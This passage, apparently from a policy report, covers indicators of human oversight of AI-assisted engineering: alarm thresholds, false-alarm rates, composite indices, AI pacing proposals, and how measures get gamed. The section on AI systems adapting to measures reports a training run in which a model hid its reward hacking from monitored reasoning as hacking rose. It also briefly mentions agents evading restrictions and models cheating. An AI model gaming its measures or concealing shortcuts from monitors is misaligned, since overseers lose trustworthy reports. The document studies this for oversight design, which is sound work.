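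Leaks are the hardest risk to limit. A government file on how every developer divides its computing power would interest rivals and foreign intelligence services. Companies could report ranges instead of exact figures, such as 5% to 10% of computing power for safety research, although a range would hide small declines. An agency could wait six months before publishing totals, as long as companies send it their figures promptly.

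## Setting baselines, thresholds and responses

An organisation should decide how large a change in an indicator requires a response, and what that response will be, before it sees the figures. A manager who sets the minimum acceptable review coverage after coverage has fallen to 72% will be tempted to choose 70% to avoid having to respond.

### From a definition to a response

Suppose a team merges 400 changes a quarter and wants an alarm on review coverage. Its written plan might look like this.

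| Item | What the team writes down |
|---|---|
| Definition | Share of merged changes that a person other than the author reviewed before merging; bots don't count |
| Baseline | 80%, the average of the eight quarters before the team adopted agents, with a standard deviation of 2 points |
| Interval | Calculate monthly, compare with the thresholds quarterly |
| Thresholds | An early warning for unusual falls, and a floor of 70% |
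| Response to a warning | An engineer from another team re-reviews 30 merged changes within two weeks |
| Response below the floor | No merging without a named reviewer until coverage is back above 75% |
| Who acts | The head of engineering, or a named deputy |

The standard deviation describes how far a typical quarter lies from the average. Some of this variation would occur by chance even if reviewers' habits never changed. For a share *p* of *n* changes, chance alone gives a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is 2 points when *p* is 80% and *n* is 400. In a company that merges 10,000 changes a quarter, it would be only 0.4 points, so a two-point fall across the whole company would be alarming even though the same fall in one team could easily be chance.

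The team can reconstruct its baseline for coverage from old pull-request records. It has no such records for planted faults or comprehension audits, so the first round of each has to serve as the baseline, even if some oversight has already been lost. A baseline also describes only what people used to do, so stable results don't show that oversight is adequate if reviewers were missing too much before the agents arrived.

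The baseline should stay fixed. If the team compares each quarter with the average of the previous four, and coverage falls by one point a quarter, every reading will be only 2.5 points below that average. Coverage could fall from 80% to 60% over five years without any quarter looking unusual. When the definition has to change, the team should recalculate the old quarters under the new definition instead of resetting the baseline to the current level.

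A shorter interval produces figures sooner but makes them noisier. With 133 changes a month, the chance variation in coverage is 3.5 points instead of 2. A longer interval adds to already long delays. A fall that begins in early January appears in the figure for the quarter ending in March. If the team allows eight weeks for late reviews, as Bodkin and colleagues do, that figure becomes final in late May, and a committee might discuss it in June. Using provisional figures would cut this five-month delay by two months.

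The escaped-fault formula can help set the floor for coverage. Suppose 2.5% of the team's changes are faulty, which makes 10 faults a quarter, and reviewers catch 60% of the faults in what they review. If the team will tolerate at most six escaped faults a quarter, coverage has to be at least 67%, so a floor of 70% leaves a small margin. But if the catch rate drops to 30%, seven faults escape even with full coverage, so the catch rate needs its own threshold.

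### Three alarm rules on the same figures

Now suppose coverage falls by one point a quarter, to 79% in quarter 1, 78% in quarter 2 and so on, with no chance variation. The 70% floor triggers an alarm in quarter 11, when coverage reaches 69%.

Factories have long monitored their machines with a limit three standard deviations from the normal level. Here that limit is 80 − 3 × 2 = 74%, and coverage falls below it in quarter 7. Both rules use one quarter's figure at a time, so they don't take into account that coverage has fallen several times in a row.

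A cumulative sum uses that information by keeping a running total of the shortfalls. Each quarter, the team subtracts coverage from the 80% baseline to get the shortfall. It then subtracts an allowance of 1 point, so that small wobbles don't build up, and adds the result to the total. If the total would go below zero, the team sets it to zero, so that good quarters in the past can't hide a later decline. The alarm sounds when the total exceeds 8. With *x* for coverage in quarter *t* and *S* for the total:

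*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + (80 − *x*ₜ) − 1)

| Quarter | Coverage | Shortfall | Shortfall minus allowance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 78% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 77% | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 76% | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 75% | 5 | 4 | 10 (alarm) |

The allowance is usually half the smallest fall that the team wants to detect, so an allowance of 1 point suits a team that wants to detect falls of 2 points or more.

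The cumulative sum gives more false alarms than the three-standard-deviation limit. If coverage never really changes and its quarterly variation follows a bell curve, the cumulative sum gives a false alarm about once in 340 quarters and the limit about once in 740. The 70% floor almost never gives one. A single team would rarely see a false alarm, but a company that tracks five indicators in each of 20 teams has 100 series. It would get a false alarm about every ten months from the cumulative sums and about every 22 months from the limits.

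The team can adjust the timing of the alarm and the rate of false alarms by changing the alarm level. Lowering it from 8 to 4 brings the alarm forward to quarter 4, but false alarms then occur about once every 39 quarters. Raising it from 8 to 9.5 makes false alarms about as rare as with the three-standard-deviation limit, and the alarm still sounds in quarter 5.

Noise narrows the cumulative sum's lead over the 74% limit, because a single reading can fall below the limit early by chance. With a standard deviation of 2 points around the same decline, the limit would trigger an alarm after about 5.5 quarters on average and the cumulative sum after about 4.7. The cumulative sum is also sensitive to errors in the baseline. If true coverage was always 79% but the team recorded a baseline of 80%, the error uses up the whole allowance, and false alarms occur about once every 27 quarters instead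 of once every 340.

If coverage instead drops suddenly, by 7 points in a single quarter, the limit triggers an alarm at once, while the cumulative sum reaches only 6 and needs another quarter to do so. The team can run both rules and keep the floor to mark what it considers unacceptable, whatever the trend.

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, proposed a similar pairing for AI developers in a talk at Anthropic in September 2023. The warning sign for gradual acceleration was that AI had doubled the pace of software progress, so that three years' worth at the 2020–2023 rate arrived in under 18 months. The sign for a sudden jump was that an AI system could complete a wide range of difficult AI research tasks by itself. If either sign appeared, the company would pause unless it already had certain protections, including outside oversight of its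 most important decisions. If the evidence was ambiguous, the company would give the new model to a small fraction of staff and measure the effect on their productivity. Davidson's signs concern how fast AI is progressing, but an oversight threshold also needs the dated baseline, level and response that his proposal includes.

### How often an alarm is real

If erosion of oversight is rare, most alarms will be false even when the indicator is fairly accurate. Suppose erosion starts in 2% of quarters, and the alarm sounds in 80% of those quarters and 5% of the others. Among 10,000 quarterly readings from many teams, the alarm would sound in 160 of the 200 quarters in which erosion starts and in 490 of the other 9,800. Only 160 of the 650 alarms, or about one in four, would be real.

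Managers who don't expect most alarms to be false may conclude after three false alarms that the indicator is useless. But an alarm raises the probability of a real problem from 2% to 25%, which is enough to justify a closer look but not to stop work.

A second indicator with the same accuracy makes a large difference if its errors are independent of the first one's.

| The team acts when | Real cases caught, of 200 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
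|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator alone gives an alarm | 160 | 490 | 25% |
| Both give an alarm | 128 | 25 | 84% |
| At least one of two gives an alarm | 192 | 956 | 17% |

Requiring both alarms removes 95% of the false alarms but misses another 32 real cases. The team can save resources by running the indicator that needs fewer resources all the time and the other only after an alarm. In this example, 650 of the 10,000 readings would require the second measurement.

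Independence between indicators is hard to achieve. Coverage and comments per thousand lines both come from pull-request records, so one logging error can distort both. If the second indicator gave a false alarm 40% of the time that the first one did, there would be 196 joint false alarms instead of 25, and only 40% of joint alarms would be real. Coverage and the catch rate on planted faults make a better pair because they come from different data.

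The 2% is an assumption, and nobody knows the true figure. If erosion instead started in 10% of quarters, 64% of the single indicator's alarms would be real. A team should therefore take an alarm more seriously just after it has adopted a much more capable agent or lost several experienced reviewers, when a real decline is more likely.

### One index or several indicators

A board may ask for a single oversight score. The standard guide to building one is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. According to the handbook, people find one index easier to interpret than many separate indicators, but a badly built index can mislead them, and an index can disguise serious failings in one of its parts.

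The handbook illustrates the problem with two countries, one scoring 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four measures and the other scoring 6 on all four. Both average 6, although the first does badly on three measures, because adding scores lets a strength in one area make up for a weakness in another. A geometric mean, the fourth root of the four scores multiplied together, reduces this effect and gives 2.1 for the first country and 6 for the second.

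The same thing can happen with oversight. In the made-up index below, every indicator starts at 100.

| Indicator | Baseline | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Review coverage (80%, then 96%) | 100 | 120 |
| Comments per thousand lines | 100 | 120 |
| Hours spent on review | 100 | 110 |
| Catch rate on planted faults (60%, then 30%) | 100 | 50 |
| Ordinary average | 100 | 100 |
| Geometric mean | 100 | 94 |

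Reviewers now miss 70% of the faults in the work they review, yet the average hasn't moved and the geometric mean has fallen by only 6%. Multiplying coverage by the catch rate, as in the escaped-fault formula, shows the damage much better. The share of all faults that review removes has fallen from 48% to 29%. That product is also a composite, but it follows from how faults escape, whereas the index weights every indicator equally for no particular reason.

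Keeping the indicators separate also makes a false alarm more likely. If a panel has ten independent indicators and each gives a false alarm in 5% of quarters, there will be at least one false alarm in about 40% of quarters. The team can set each indicator's threshold so that it triggers less easily, or wait for two alarms before taking any expensive step. Waiting for two alarms also follows Chan and colleagues' advice to read metrics in combination without adding them up.

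If a board insists on one number, the team should follow the handbook's advice on sensitivity by recalculating the index with different weights and methods and reporting how much the result changes. It should also show the parts next to the total, and keep an alarm on any critical part active even when the total looks healthy.

### Checking the indicators against outcomes

There is no recorded case of an organisation permanently losing oversight of its AI systems, so nobody can check which indicators would have predicted it. CSET warns that the most extreme scenarios of automated research may be difficult to detect or to rule out in advance. An organisation can still test its indicators against smaller failures that would probably come first, such as failed comprehension audits and faults that escape review.

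In their proposed pilot, Bodkin and colleagues would count minor gaps in understanding as well as outright failures, because they think outright failures may be too rare to analyse. The minor gaps would include those found in audits that a team passes. If there were enough minor gaps, the researchers would test whether the metrics from staff's work with agents predict them. They would write down the outcomes to measure before the pilot began, so that nobody could search through dozens of metrics afterwards for one that happened to fit.

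More audits may be needed than the pilot's 22. Suppose auditors examine 40 contributions, half of which had unusually few review comments, and find gaps in understanding in 8 of those 20 (40%) and 3 of the other 20 (15%). Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large in the same direction about 8% of the time. With twice as many audits and the same percentages, that probability would be about 1%. The auditors should also not know which contributions the indicator flagged, or they may look harder for gaps in those.

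To test whether an indicator gives early warning, a company can compare it with later outcomes. It might check whether teams whose comment rates fell most in the first quarter had more escaped faults per merged change in the second and third. Teams that adopt agents quickly may have fewer comments and more faults for other reasons, such as working on unfamiliar projects, so it helps to compare teams doing similar work. The company also has to include teams whose comment rates fell without a later rise in faults. If it looks only at the quarters before known incidents, almost any indicator will seem to have given a warning.

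Another test is to lower oversight on purpose where this is safe. A team could approve changes to an internal test page for two weeks without reading them. If the indicators for that page don't move, they are unlikely to detect the same behaviour in the payment system. The test shows only whether an indicator responds to an abrupt change, but it takes little time and can expose broken logging before anyone relies on it.

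### The dispute over fixed thresholds

Many AI researchers doubt that fixed thresholds can work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Twenty of them called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Yet they were divided over "red lines", limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments if crossed.

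One objection is that a limit precise enough to check may have little to do with the danger. One interviewee said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the underlying risk. For example, a limit on a benchmark score is easy to verify, but a model could exceed it without being dangerous. Nobody knows how to measure "autonomous self-improvement", which is closer to what people fear.

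They also worried about enforcement. One researcher at an AI company thought getting people to verify compliance would be "a nightmare", and others feared it would require unjustifiable surveillance. Timing was also a concern, because a limit could take effect too early and block useful work, or too late to be useful. A former employee of an AI company described red lines as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

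The researchers had invited 182 people, and those who accepted were not a random sample, so the split is weak evidence of opinion in the field. The arguments matter more, and they apply unevenly to oversight indicators. The problem of precision applies fully, because a team can measure review coverage exactly while learning little about whether anyone understood the code. Enforcement is easier inside a company, which already holds its own logs. How much timing matters depends on the response. If an early alarm takes up two weeks of one engineer's time, setting the threshold somewhat too high does little harm.

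Five interviewees clearly preferred transparency to rigid limits. One wanted mandatory reporting and monitoring, so that people could make informed decisions as events unfolded. Another, at an AI company, expected any threshold chosen now to look "pretty silly" in hindsight. Reporting doesn't require anyone to know the right threshold in advance, but it leaves the decision to people who will face pressure to carry on when the figures arrive.

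Bodkin and colleagues make the opposite complaint, that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said what level of its published figures would trigger limits. Anthropic's threshold for the pace of AI progress doesn't concern whether people understand the work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would stop if it ever came to believe that it could not build AI safely, but he doesn't name any measurement that would lead it to stop.

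According to Bodkin and colleagues, existing proposals for pausing depend on what a model can do, on evidence of misalignment, or on inputs such as computing power. They would instead make development conditional on people's ability to explain their work. A failed audit is easier to act on than a fall in comments per thousand lines, but auditors still have to set a threshold for an adequate answer, and Bodkin and colleagues describe their grading rubrics as immature.

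The best argument for settling thresholds early is that people who disagree about the future can still agree on a conditional rule. Under IFP's proposed definition of "pacing", governments would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If AI companies crossed a threshold, governments would encourage them to move resources to safety research or to wider use of existing AI. IFP fears that without preparation, a frightened public might demand something much cruder, such as a ban on new data centres. Someone who expects progress to level off gives up little by accepting a limit they think nobody will reach. In the same way, a manager who is sure that reviewers will keep up with the agents should not object to a minimum catch rate.

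The interviewees who wanted adaptable rules also have a point, since a sensible level of coverage for 2026 may be wrong in 2028. A team can review its thresholds once a year and record its reasons for any change. It should not be able to change a threshold while its alarm is active.

### Choosing a response

The response to an alarm should be in proportion to the probability *p* that the alarm is real. If a response costs *C* either way and prevents harm worth *B* when the alarm is real, it is worthwhile when *pB* is greater than *C*. When one indicator raises the alarm and *p* is 25%, the harm prevented has to be worth more than four times the cost of the response. When two independent indicators agree and *p* is 84%, it has to be worth more than about 1.2 times the cost. A single alarm therefore justifies a few extra audits or a second look at recent changes, while an alarm confirmed by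 a second independent indicator can justify slowing the merging of code, moving engineers from development to review, or taking a task back from the agents.

The measures should also address the cause. If the catch rate has fallen because reviewers have too much to read, merging code more slowly will help. If it has fallen because nobody understands the payment code, people need time to study it, and slower merging only limits the damage in the meantime. A bank whose staff have stopped questioning its credit system could have them judge a share of applications before they see the AI's recommendation.

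Developers could also slow AI development. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes four ways the US government could require this.

| Rule | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause on improving models | All computing power goes to serving customers | Companies may generate training data in advance and use it later |
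| Minimum shares of computing power | 70% for customers, 25% for published safety research | Safety research can also improve capabilities |
| Age limit on models that do AI research | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago | Auditors have to recognise what counts as AI research |
| Cap on risk | Less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month | Assessors' estimates are subjective |

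The group saw the pause as a stopgap and recommended following it with either minimum shares or an age limit. Minimum shares of 70% and 25% would leave 5% of computing power for improving capabilities. Companies would have to publish the code and results of their safety research, with a few exceptions, so a company that used its safety share to improve its models would be paying for research that benefited its competitors. The group would start with a safety share of only 5% and raise it once the arrangement produced progress in safety without too much progress in capabilities.

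An age limit slows progress most when AI is improving fastest, because a nine-month-old model is then furthest behind the newest one. The public would probably use a model before the company could use it for AI research, so outsiders would have time to discover its faults. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself have less reason to object, since they would expect the rule to make little difference.

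The cap on risk comes closest to what the group wants to control, and it would reward companies for using safer methods as well as for going slowly. Several outside assessors with employee-like access would estimate each company's risk, and the government would use a weighted average of their estimates. The group concedes that a cap of 1% a month is enormously high. For comparison, US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Companies would also press the assessors for lower estimates, and a hostile government could use the estimates to punish a company it disliked.

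In August the group considered the cap ideal if a government could run it well. By December, one of its members preferred limiting computing power for AI research to blocking a model when its safety measures are inadequate for its capabilities. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) responds to Amodei's proposal for a waiting period, in which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models for the first 60 to 90 days. A government agency could extend the period.

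Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company has also delayed its next model by six weeks, to January, and is moving more than 100 staff to safety work. Lifland estimates how much each measure would delay dangerous or highly automated AI.

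| Measure | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months until AI research is fully automated; 3.5 to 5 months until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
| Waiting period of 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks respectively |
| Starting one large training run six weeks late | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities arrive |

Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial". Lifland's figure for it is much smaller, partly because research continues while the training run waits. However, Lifland suspects that the model slightly underestimates the effect. All of these estimates are very uncertain.

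These rules reduce the amount of new work that people have to understand and give them time to understand it, but none of them restores oversight by itself. Two auditors who together complete two comprehension audits a week, the rate that Bodkin and colleagues plan for, could finish only four during a 14-day wait. A 90-day wait would allow about 25, enough for the whole proposed pilot, before the new model started work on its successor. A regulator could extend the waiting period whenever a company failed too many randomly chosen audits.

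### Who has to act

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argued that AI companies must slow the improvement of their models so that risk prevention can keep up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but questions whether the industry should police itself. Anthropic was leading that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework also says that no single company should decide the pace of AI and that the choice belongs to democratic processes. Amodei's November proposals would let the government block both the release and the internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

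Governments are too remote to respond when one team's catch rate falls, so someone inside the organisation needs to respond to most alarms. After a failed comprehension audit, Bodkin and colleagues would make a senior executive responsible for correcting the problem, while the auditors check that the restrictions hold. Whoever is responsible needs the authority to delay a release, and preferably a salary that doesn't depend on releasing on time.

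Having the response happen by default also helps. If the catch rate falls below its floor, merging slows the following Monday unless the head of engineering signs a written explanation of why it shouldn't, with a copy to the board. An executive can still overrule a false alarm, but can't delay the response by leaving the decision for the next meeting.

The plan should also state when restrictions end. If the team lifted them as soon as coverage rose from 69% to 71%, chance variation could switch them on and off every quarter. Requiring 75% coverage before lifting them prevents most of this. A new test with planted faults would show whether reviewers are catching more faults or only approving more.

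## How indicators get gamed, and what makes it harder

Gaming an indicator means improving it without improving what it is meant to measure. If low review coverage can delay a release, for example, the team has a reason to keep the figure high whether or not they read the code. The general problem is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975 that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". Most people know it from a later paraphrase, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

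### Four ways a measure stops working

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways a measure can fail when it becomes a target. Only the last, adversarial Goodhart, requires anyone to work against the measure's purpose.

In the regressional form, the measure equals the goal plus random error, so picking the highest scores also favors lucky errors. Suppose a company's teams catch 60% of faults on average, and their true catch rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Testing each team with 12 planted faults adds chance variation of about 14 points. Real differences between teams account for about a third of the variance in scores, since 10² / (10² + 14²) is about 1/3. A team that finds 11 of its 12 faults scores 92%, 32 points above average, but its true rate is probably nearer 71%, so a manager who decides from this score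 that the team needs less supervision is responding mostly to luck.

The problem is worse when a few errors are enormous. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if very large errors are common enough compared with very large differences in the goal, then among the top scores, higher scores go with worse results. Comments per thousand lines could behave this way if a handful of reviewers fill the top of the ranking by leaving hundreds of trivial remarks.

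The extremal form occurs when people push a measure beyond the range in which anyone has checked it. A company might find that 30-minute reviews catch more faults than 10-minute ones, and so require two-hour reviews. Nobody has data on reviews that long, and tired reviewers may catch fewer faults.

In the causal form, the organisation changes the measure directly, which breaks its link with the goal. For example, reviewers who understand a change tend to leave more comments on it. If a new rule requires three comments on every change, reviewers will leave them without understanding the changes any better than before.

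The adversarial form involves people with their own goals. A team leader whose bonus depends on coverage can ask colleagues to approve everything before the end of the quarter. Manheim and Garrabrant call one version the cobra effect, after a story in which British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them.

### Waiting times in England

From 2001, the English health service published a star rating for each of its trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and ambulances. Managers with poor results risked dismissal. One key target was for ambulances to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's measured is what matters*, report that some ambulance trusts reached only 40% in 1999–2000. After the target began to count towards the ratings in 2002–03, even the worst trust reached nearly 70%.

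Part of this improvement came from altered records rather than faster responses. Inspectors found that a third of the trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. In accurate records, the number of calls declines unevenly from one minute to the next, with no spike at eight. A graph of the "corrected" records has a spike there, which strongly implies that someone reclassified calls that took between eight and nine minutes. Trusts also differed over which calls they counted as life-threatening, with the share ranging from under 10% to over 50%.

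Hospitals had to deal with emergency patients within four hours, and their recorded times also peaked at the limit, though less sharply. Official figures for 2004–05 showed 96% of patients in and out within four hours, but only 77% of patients in an independent survey said they had been. Doctors reported that hospitals drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations during the weeks that counted towards the target. Some hospitals left patients in ambulances outside until they could be sure of meeting the target. One hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years.

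The targets probably did some good as well. By March 2003, England reported almost nobody waiting more than 12 months for a planned admission, compared with 10% of waiting patients in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which had such ratings. Bevan and Hood conclude that nobody knows how much of the improvement was genuine, because nobody systematically audited the data.

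The ambulance graph suggests a test any organisation can run. A company that requires at least ten minutes for each review should plot all its review times, as well as the share that meets the rule. A spike just above ten minutes would suggest that reviewers were leaving the page open until the ten minutes had passed.

### Traces of gaming in a second measurement

Gaming usually improves one figure and leaves another unchanged or worse. The figures below are invented.

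| What people do | What happens to the indicator | What happens to a second measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Approve changes without reading them | Coverage rises from 80% to 95% | Catch rate on planted faults falls from 60% to 45% |
| Split changes into smaller ones | Coverage by number of changes rises from 75% to 90% | Coverage by lines stays at 60% |
| Leave AI code unlabelled | AI share falls from 80% to 60% | Spending on agents stays the same |
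| Change the denominator | Coverage rises from 80% to 85% | Excluded changes rise from 0 to 200 |
| Rehearse audit answers | Pass rate rises from 70% to 90% | Time to repair failures stays at four hours |
| Reclassify incidents | Serious incidents fall from 12 to 4 | Minor incidents rise from 30 to 38 |

In the first row, review removes 43% of all faults instead of 48%, despite the higher coverage. An honest team that tried to review more changes in the same hours could produce the same figures. Approval times help distinguish that team from one gaming the indicator, because reviewers who don't read the changes approve a 500-line change as quickly as a 50-line one.

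The second team began with 20 changes, of which colleagues reviewed 15. It then split each reviewed change into three, so colleagues now review 45 of 50. Small changes are often easier to review, so this is gaming only if reviewers pay no more attention than before. Comprehension audits are harder to avoid this way. Bodkin and colleagues define the work under audit by its purpose and effect, so the auditor can treat all the pieces as one contribution.

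If the third team merges 10,000 lines a month throughout, the number of lines it attributes to people doubles from 2,000 to 4,000, even though it has the same engineers and spends the same amount on agents. This may not be deliberate, since some tools don't add a marker by default, so the first step is to check the settings.

The fourth team reviewed 800 of 1,000 changes in one quarter and 680 of 1,000 in the next, but in the second quarter it excluded 200 unreviewed changes as "routine". This raised its coverage from 80% to 85%, when under the old definition it would have fallen to 68%. Even reasonable exclusions can affect a trend. For example, OpenAI excludes sessions with uncertain outcomes from its agents' success rates. If 60 of 100 sessions succeed, 20 fail and 20 are uncertain, the success rate is 75%. If ten of the failures become too hard to classify, the rate rises to 86% even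 though the number of successes is the same. A company should therefore publish the number of exclusions next to the rate.

Rehearsing for an audit isn't gaming if the team learns how its code works. Bodkin and colleagues cite experimental evidence that people check automated output more carefully when they feel accountable for the decision, and they expect audits to have this effect. A team that has only memorised answers will do well on familiar questions and badly on new ones, so auditors can score the two kinds of question separately.

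People can game an indicator by reclassifying what it counts wherever the categories require judgement. An engineer can record an agent's attempt to get round a restriction as a misunderstood instruction. English hospitals had to find a bed for each emergency patient within 12 hours, and some met this target by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds. A company can detect reclassification by having someone regrade a random sample of incidents from both of the quarters being compared, without seeing the original grades.

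### What companies publish and where activity moves

Second measurements help outsiders only if the company publishes them. A company can mislead readers without altering any figure, by choosing which ones to report. If it tracks ten indicators that drift up or down by chance, about five will improve in a given quarter, and a report on those five will show only improvement. Redactions can have a similar effect, as with the evidence about Anthropic that METR could not publish.

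OpenAI believes the law should require AI companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Such a law would limit selective reporting only if it specified the indicators. Otherwise a company could stop reporting an indicator when the results became unfavourable and explain, perhaps truthfully, that it had found a better measure. Without a law, a company can still publish its list of indicators before it collects the data, and give a reason for each one it later stops reporting.

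Activity can also move outside a rule's scope. When OpenAI restricted its Astra-class models in August 2026, about 85% of the computing power they lost went to other models. Total computing power barely changed, at least across the reinforcement learning workloads that OpenAI analysed.

OpenAI describes the pattern as consistent with substitution, and mentions anecdotal reports of researchers finding other uses for the computing power. It does not present this as evasion, and nothing in the figures suggests that anyone broke the rule. The restriction was meant to keep Astra in more secure environments, and it may have done that well. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* adds that the figures also measure how much a safety restriction achieves in a company that wanted it to work. The restriction did very little to slow research overall.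 Astra's loss of computing power also does not mean that a lot of risky research stopped, because most of the Astra computing between 20 July and 6 August was for testing safety and security improvements.

Someone who tracked only the restricted models would have greatly overestimated the effect, so an indicator should cover both sides of any boundary that a rule creates. A bank that requires a person to decide on loans above £10,000 should also watch for a cluster of automated loans at £9,900. A team that has to review every change to its payment code should check whether payment rules have started appearing in settings files that don't require review.

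### When AI systems adapt to the measure

Goodhart's law also applies to AI systems. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied the effects of training a model to score highly on an imperfect measure of quality. It did not study the adversarial form of the law, in which a model manipulates the measure, because its models were not capable enough to do this. It warned that its results might not hold for models that were.

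A model can also learn to do well on a measure without any plan to deceive. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. These shortcuts are known as reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results, which Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes:

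| Over the course of training | Change |
|---|---|
| Words about reward hacking in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of reward hacking in the solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The last row gives a share of the shortcuts, not their number. If the number also rose by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the unmentioned ones rose from 11 to 46. An indicator that searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the behaviour became more common and harder to see.

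In a comparable run where the scorer could no longer see the model's reasoning, words about hacking stayed roughly as frequent throughout. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall. Training rewarded reasoning that left out the shortcut, so such reasoning became more common. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the percentages may differ elsewhere.

Dragan and Popa give the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The same applies to any indicator that relies on AI systems' own accounts. If a company uses the indicator to train the systems, it can no longer trust the indicator to monitor them. Keeping the indicator out of training means the company gives up an easy way to discourage behaviour it can see.

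*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports a finding that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Such evidence is most convincing when testers check both the finished work and the model's explanation of it for cheating.

### Defences and their costs

The easiest defence against gaming is to imagine how people would cheat an indicator before introducing it. Manheim (2020) recommends this in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* and calls it "pre-gaming". For example, reviewers could spend an hour trying to raise their own coverage without reading anything. Manheim warns against answering each trick with a detailed rule, because such rules also stop people from finding better ways to do the job.

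Pairing indicators works best when gaming one makes the other look worse, as when hasty approvals lower the catch rate. The second indicator takes extra work, such as the three working days a quarter needed to plant 12 faults, and people may learn to game it too. Adding more indicators helps little if the same trick defeats them all. Manheim gives the example of testing students in more subjects, which does nothing to stop cheating in exams.

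Random audits are harder to prepare for. Bevan and Hood compare them with speed cameras when drivers know where the cameras are but not which ones are switched on. If a team approves one change in ten without reading it, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one such change. Checking the sample takes an experienced engineer 15 hours, at half an hour per change. Short notice stops a team from bringing in extra reviewers for the audit, the way the hospitals brought in extra staff, but it interrupts work, and the people the auditors pick may feel unfairly treated.

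Outsiders have less reason to overlook gaming. In the Soviet Union, supervisors answered for the same production figures as the factories they supervised, so they tolerated gaming or even encouraged it. Auditors found that nine English trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, and five of those cases had come to light only after outside pressure. But outsiders need access to a company's secrets and months to learn how it works, and their independence helps little if they rely on figures the company has prepared. They should take the data from the original logs or ask the people affected, as the patient survey did.

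Fixing definitions in advance prevents a company from choosing the most flattering one later. But it also lets everyone know exactly what to game, and a definition can become outdated as the work changes. Bevan and Hood suggest publishing the process beforehand and the details only afterwards. For example, a company could announce that an auditor will make one of four checks each quarter, and give the auditor a sealed description of all four. The team would not know which check to prepare for, and the company could not change the definitions after seeing the results.

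Keeping a measure confidential makes gaming even harder. Harold Shipman, an English doctor, killed at least 215 patients. Statistical monitoring of deaths, applied to historical data, would have identified him in 1988. Bevan and Hood think that if Shipman had known the alarm level, he would have kept the number of deaths below it. But people gradually work out a secret measure by seeing what gets rewarded, and staff cannot improve on a measure they don't know about. Confidential reporting to auditors or officials, which Chan and colleagues suggest, protects trade secrets but doesn't stop a company from gaming figures it calculates itself, because the company still knows the measure.

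Staff often know about gaming long before it shows up in an indicator. Bevan and Hood cite research on nursing homes in the United States and Australia, where inspectors rarely completed a visit without a useful tip-off from an employee. Engineers who report that colleagues approve code without reading it need someone outside their own management to tell, and protection from losing their job or bonus. The organisation has to investigate mistaken and malicious reports as well as true ones. In a team of four, it may be impossible to hide who made the report.

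A company also has to treat honest teams well. St George's, a London hospital trust, twice drew attention to poor results in its own transplant programme and suspended the work itself. If a company punishes such admissions as harshly as failures it discovers, its teams will learn to keep quiet.

### Whether mandatory approvals are worth it

Engineers often object, with reason, that mandatory approvals slow work down without making anything safer. Suppose a company requires a person to approve 1,000 AI-written changes a month, ten of which are faulty. At five minutes each, the approvals take 83 hours, and every change waits in a queue. If such quick reading catches 5% of the faulty changes, the company finds one every two months.

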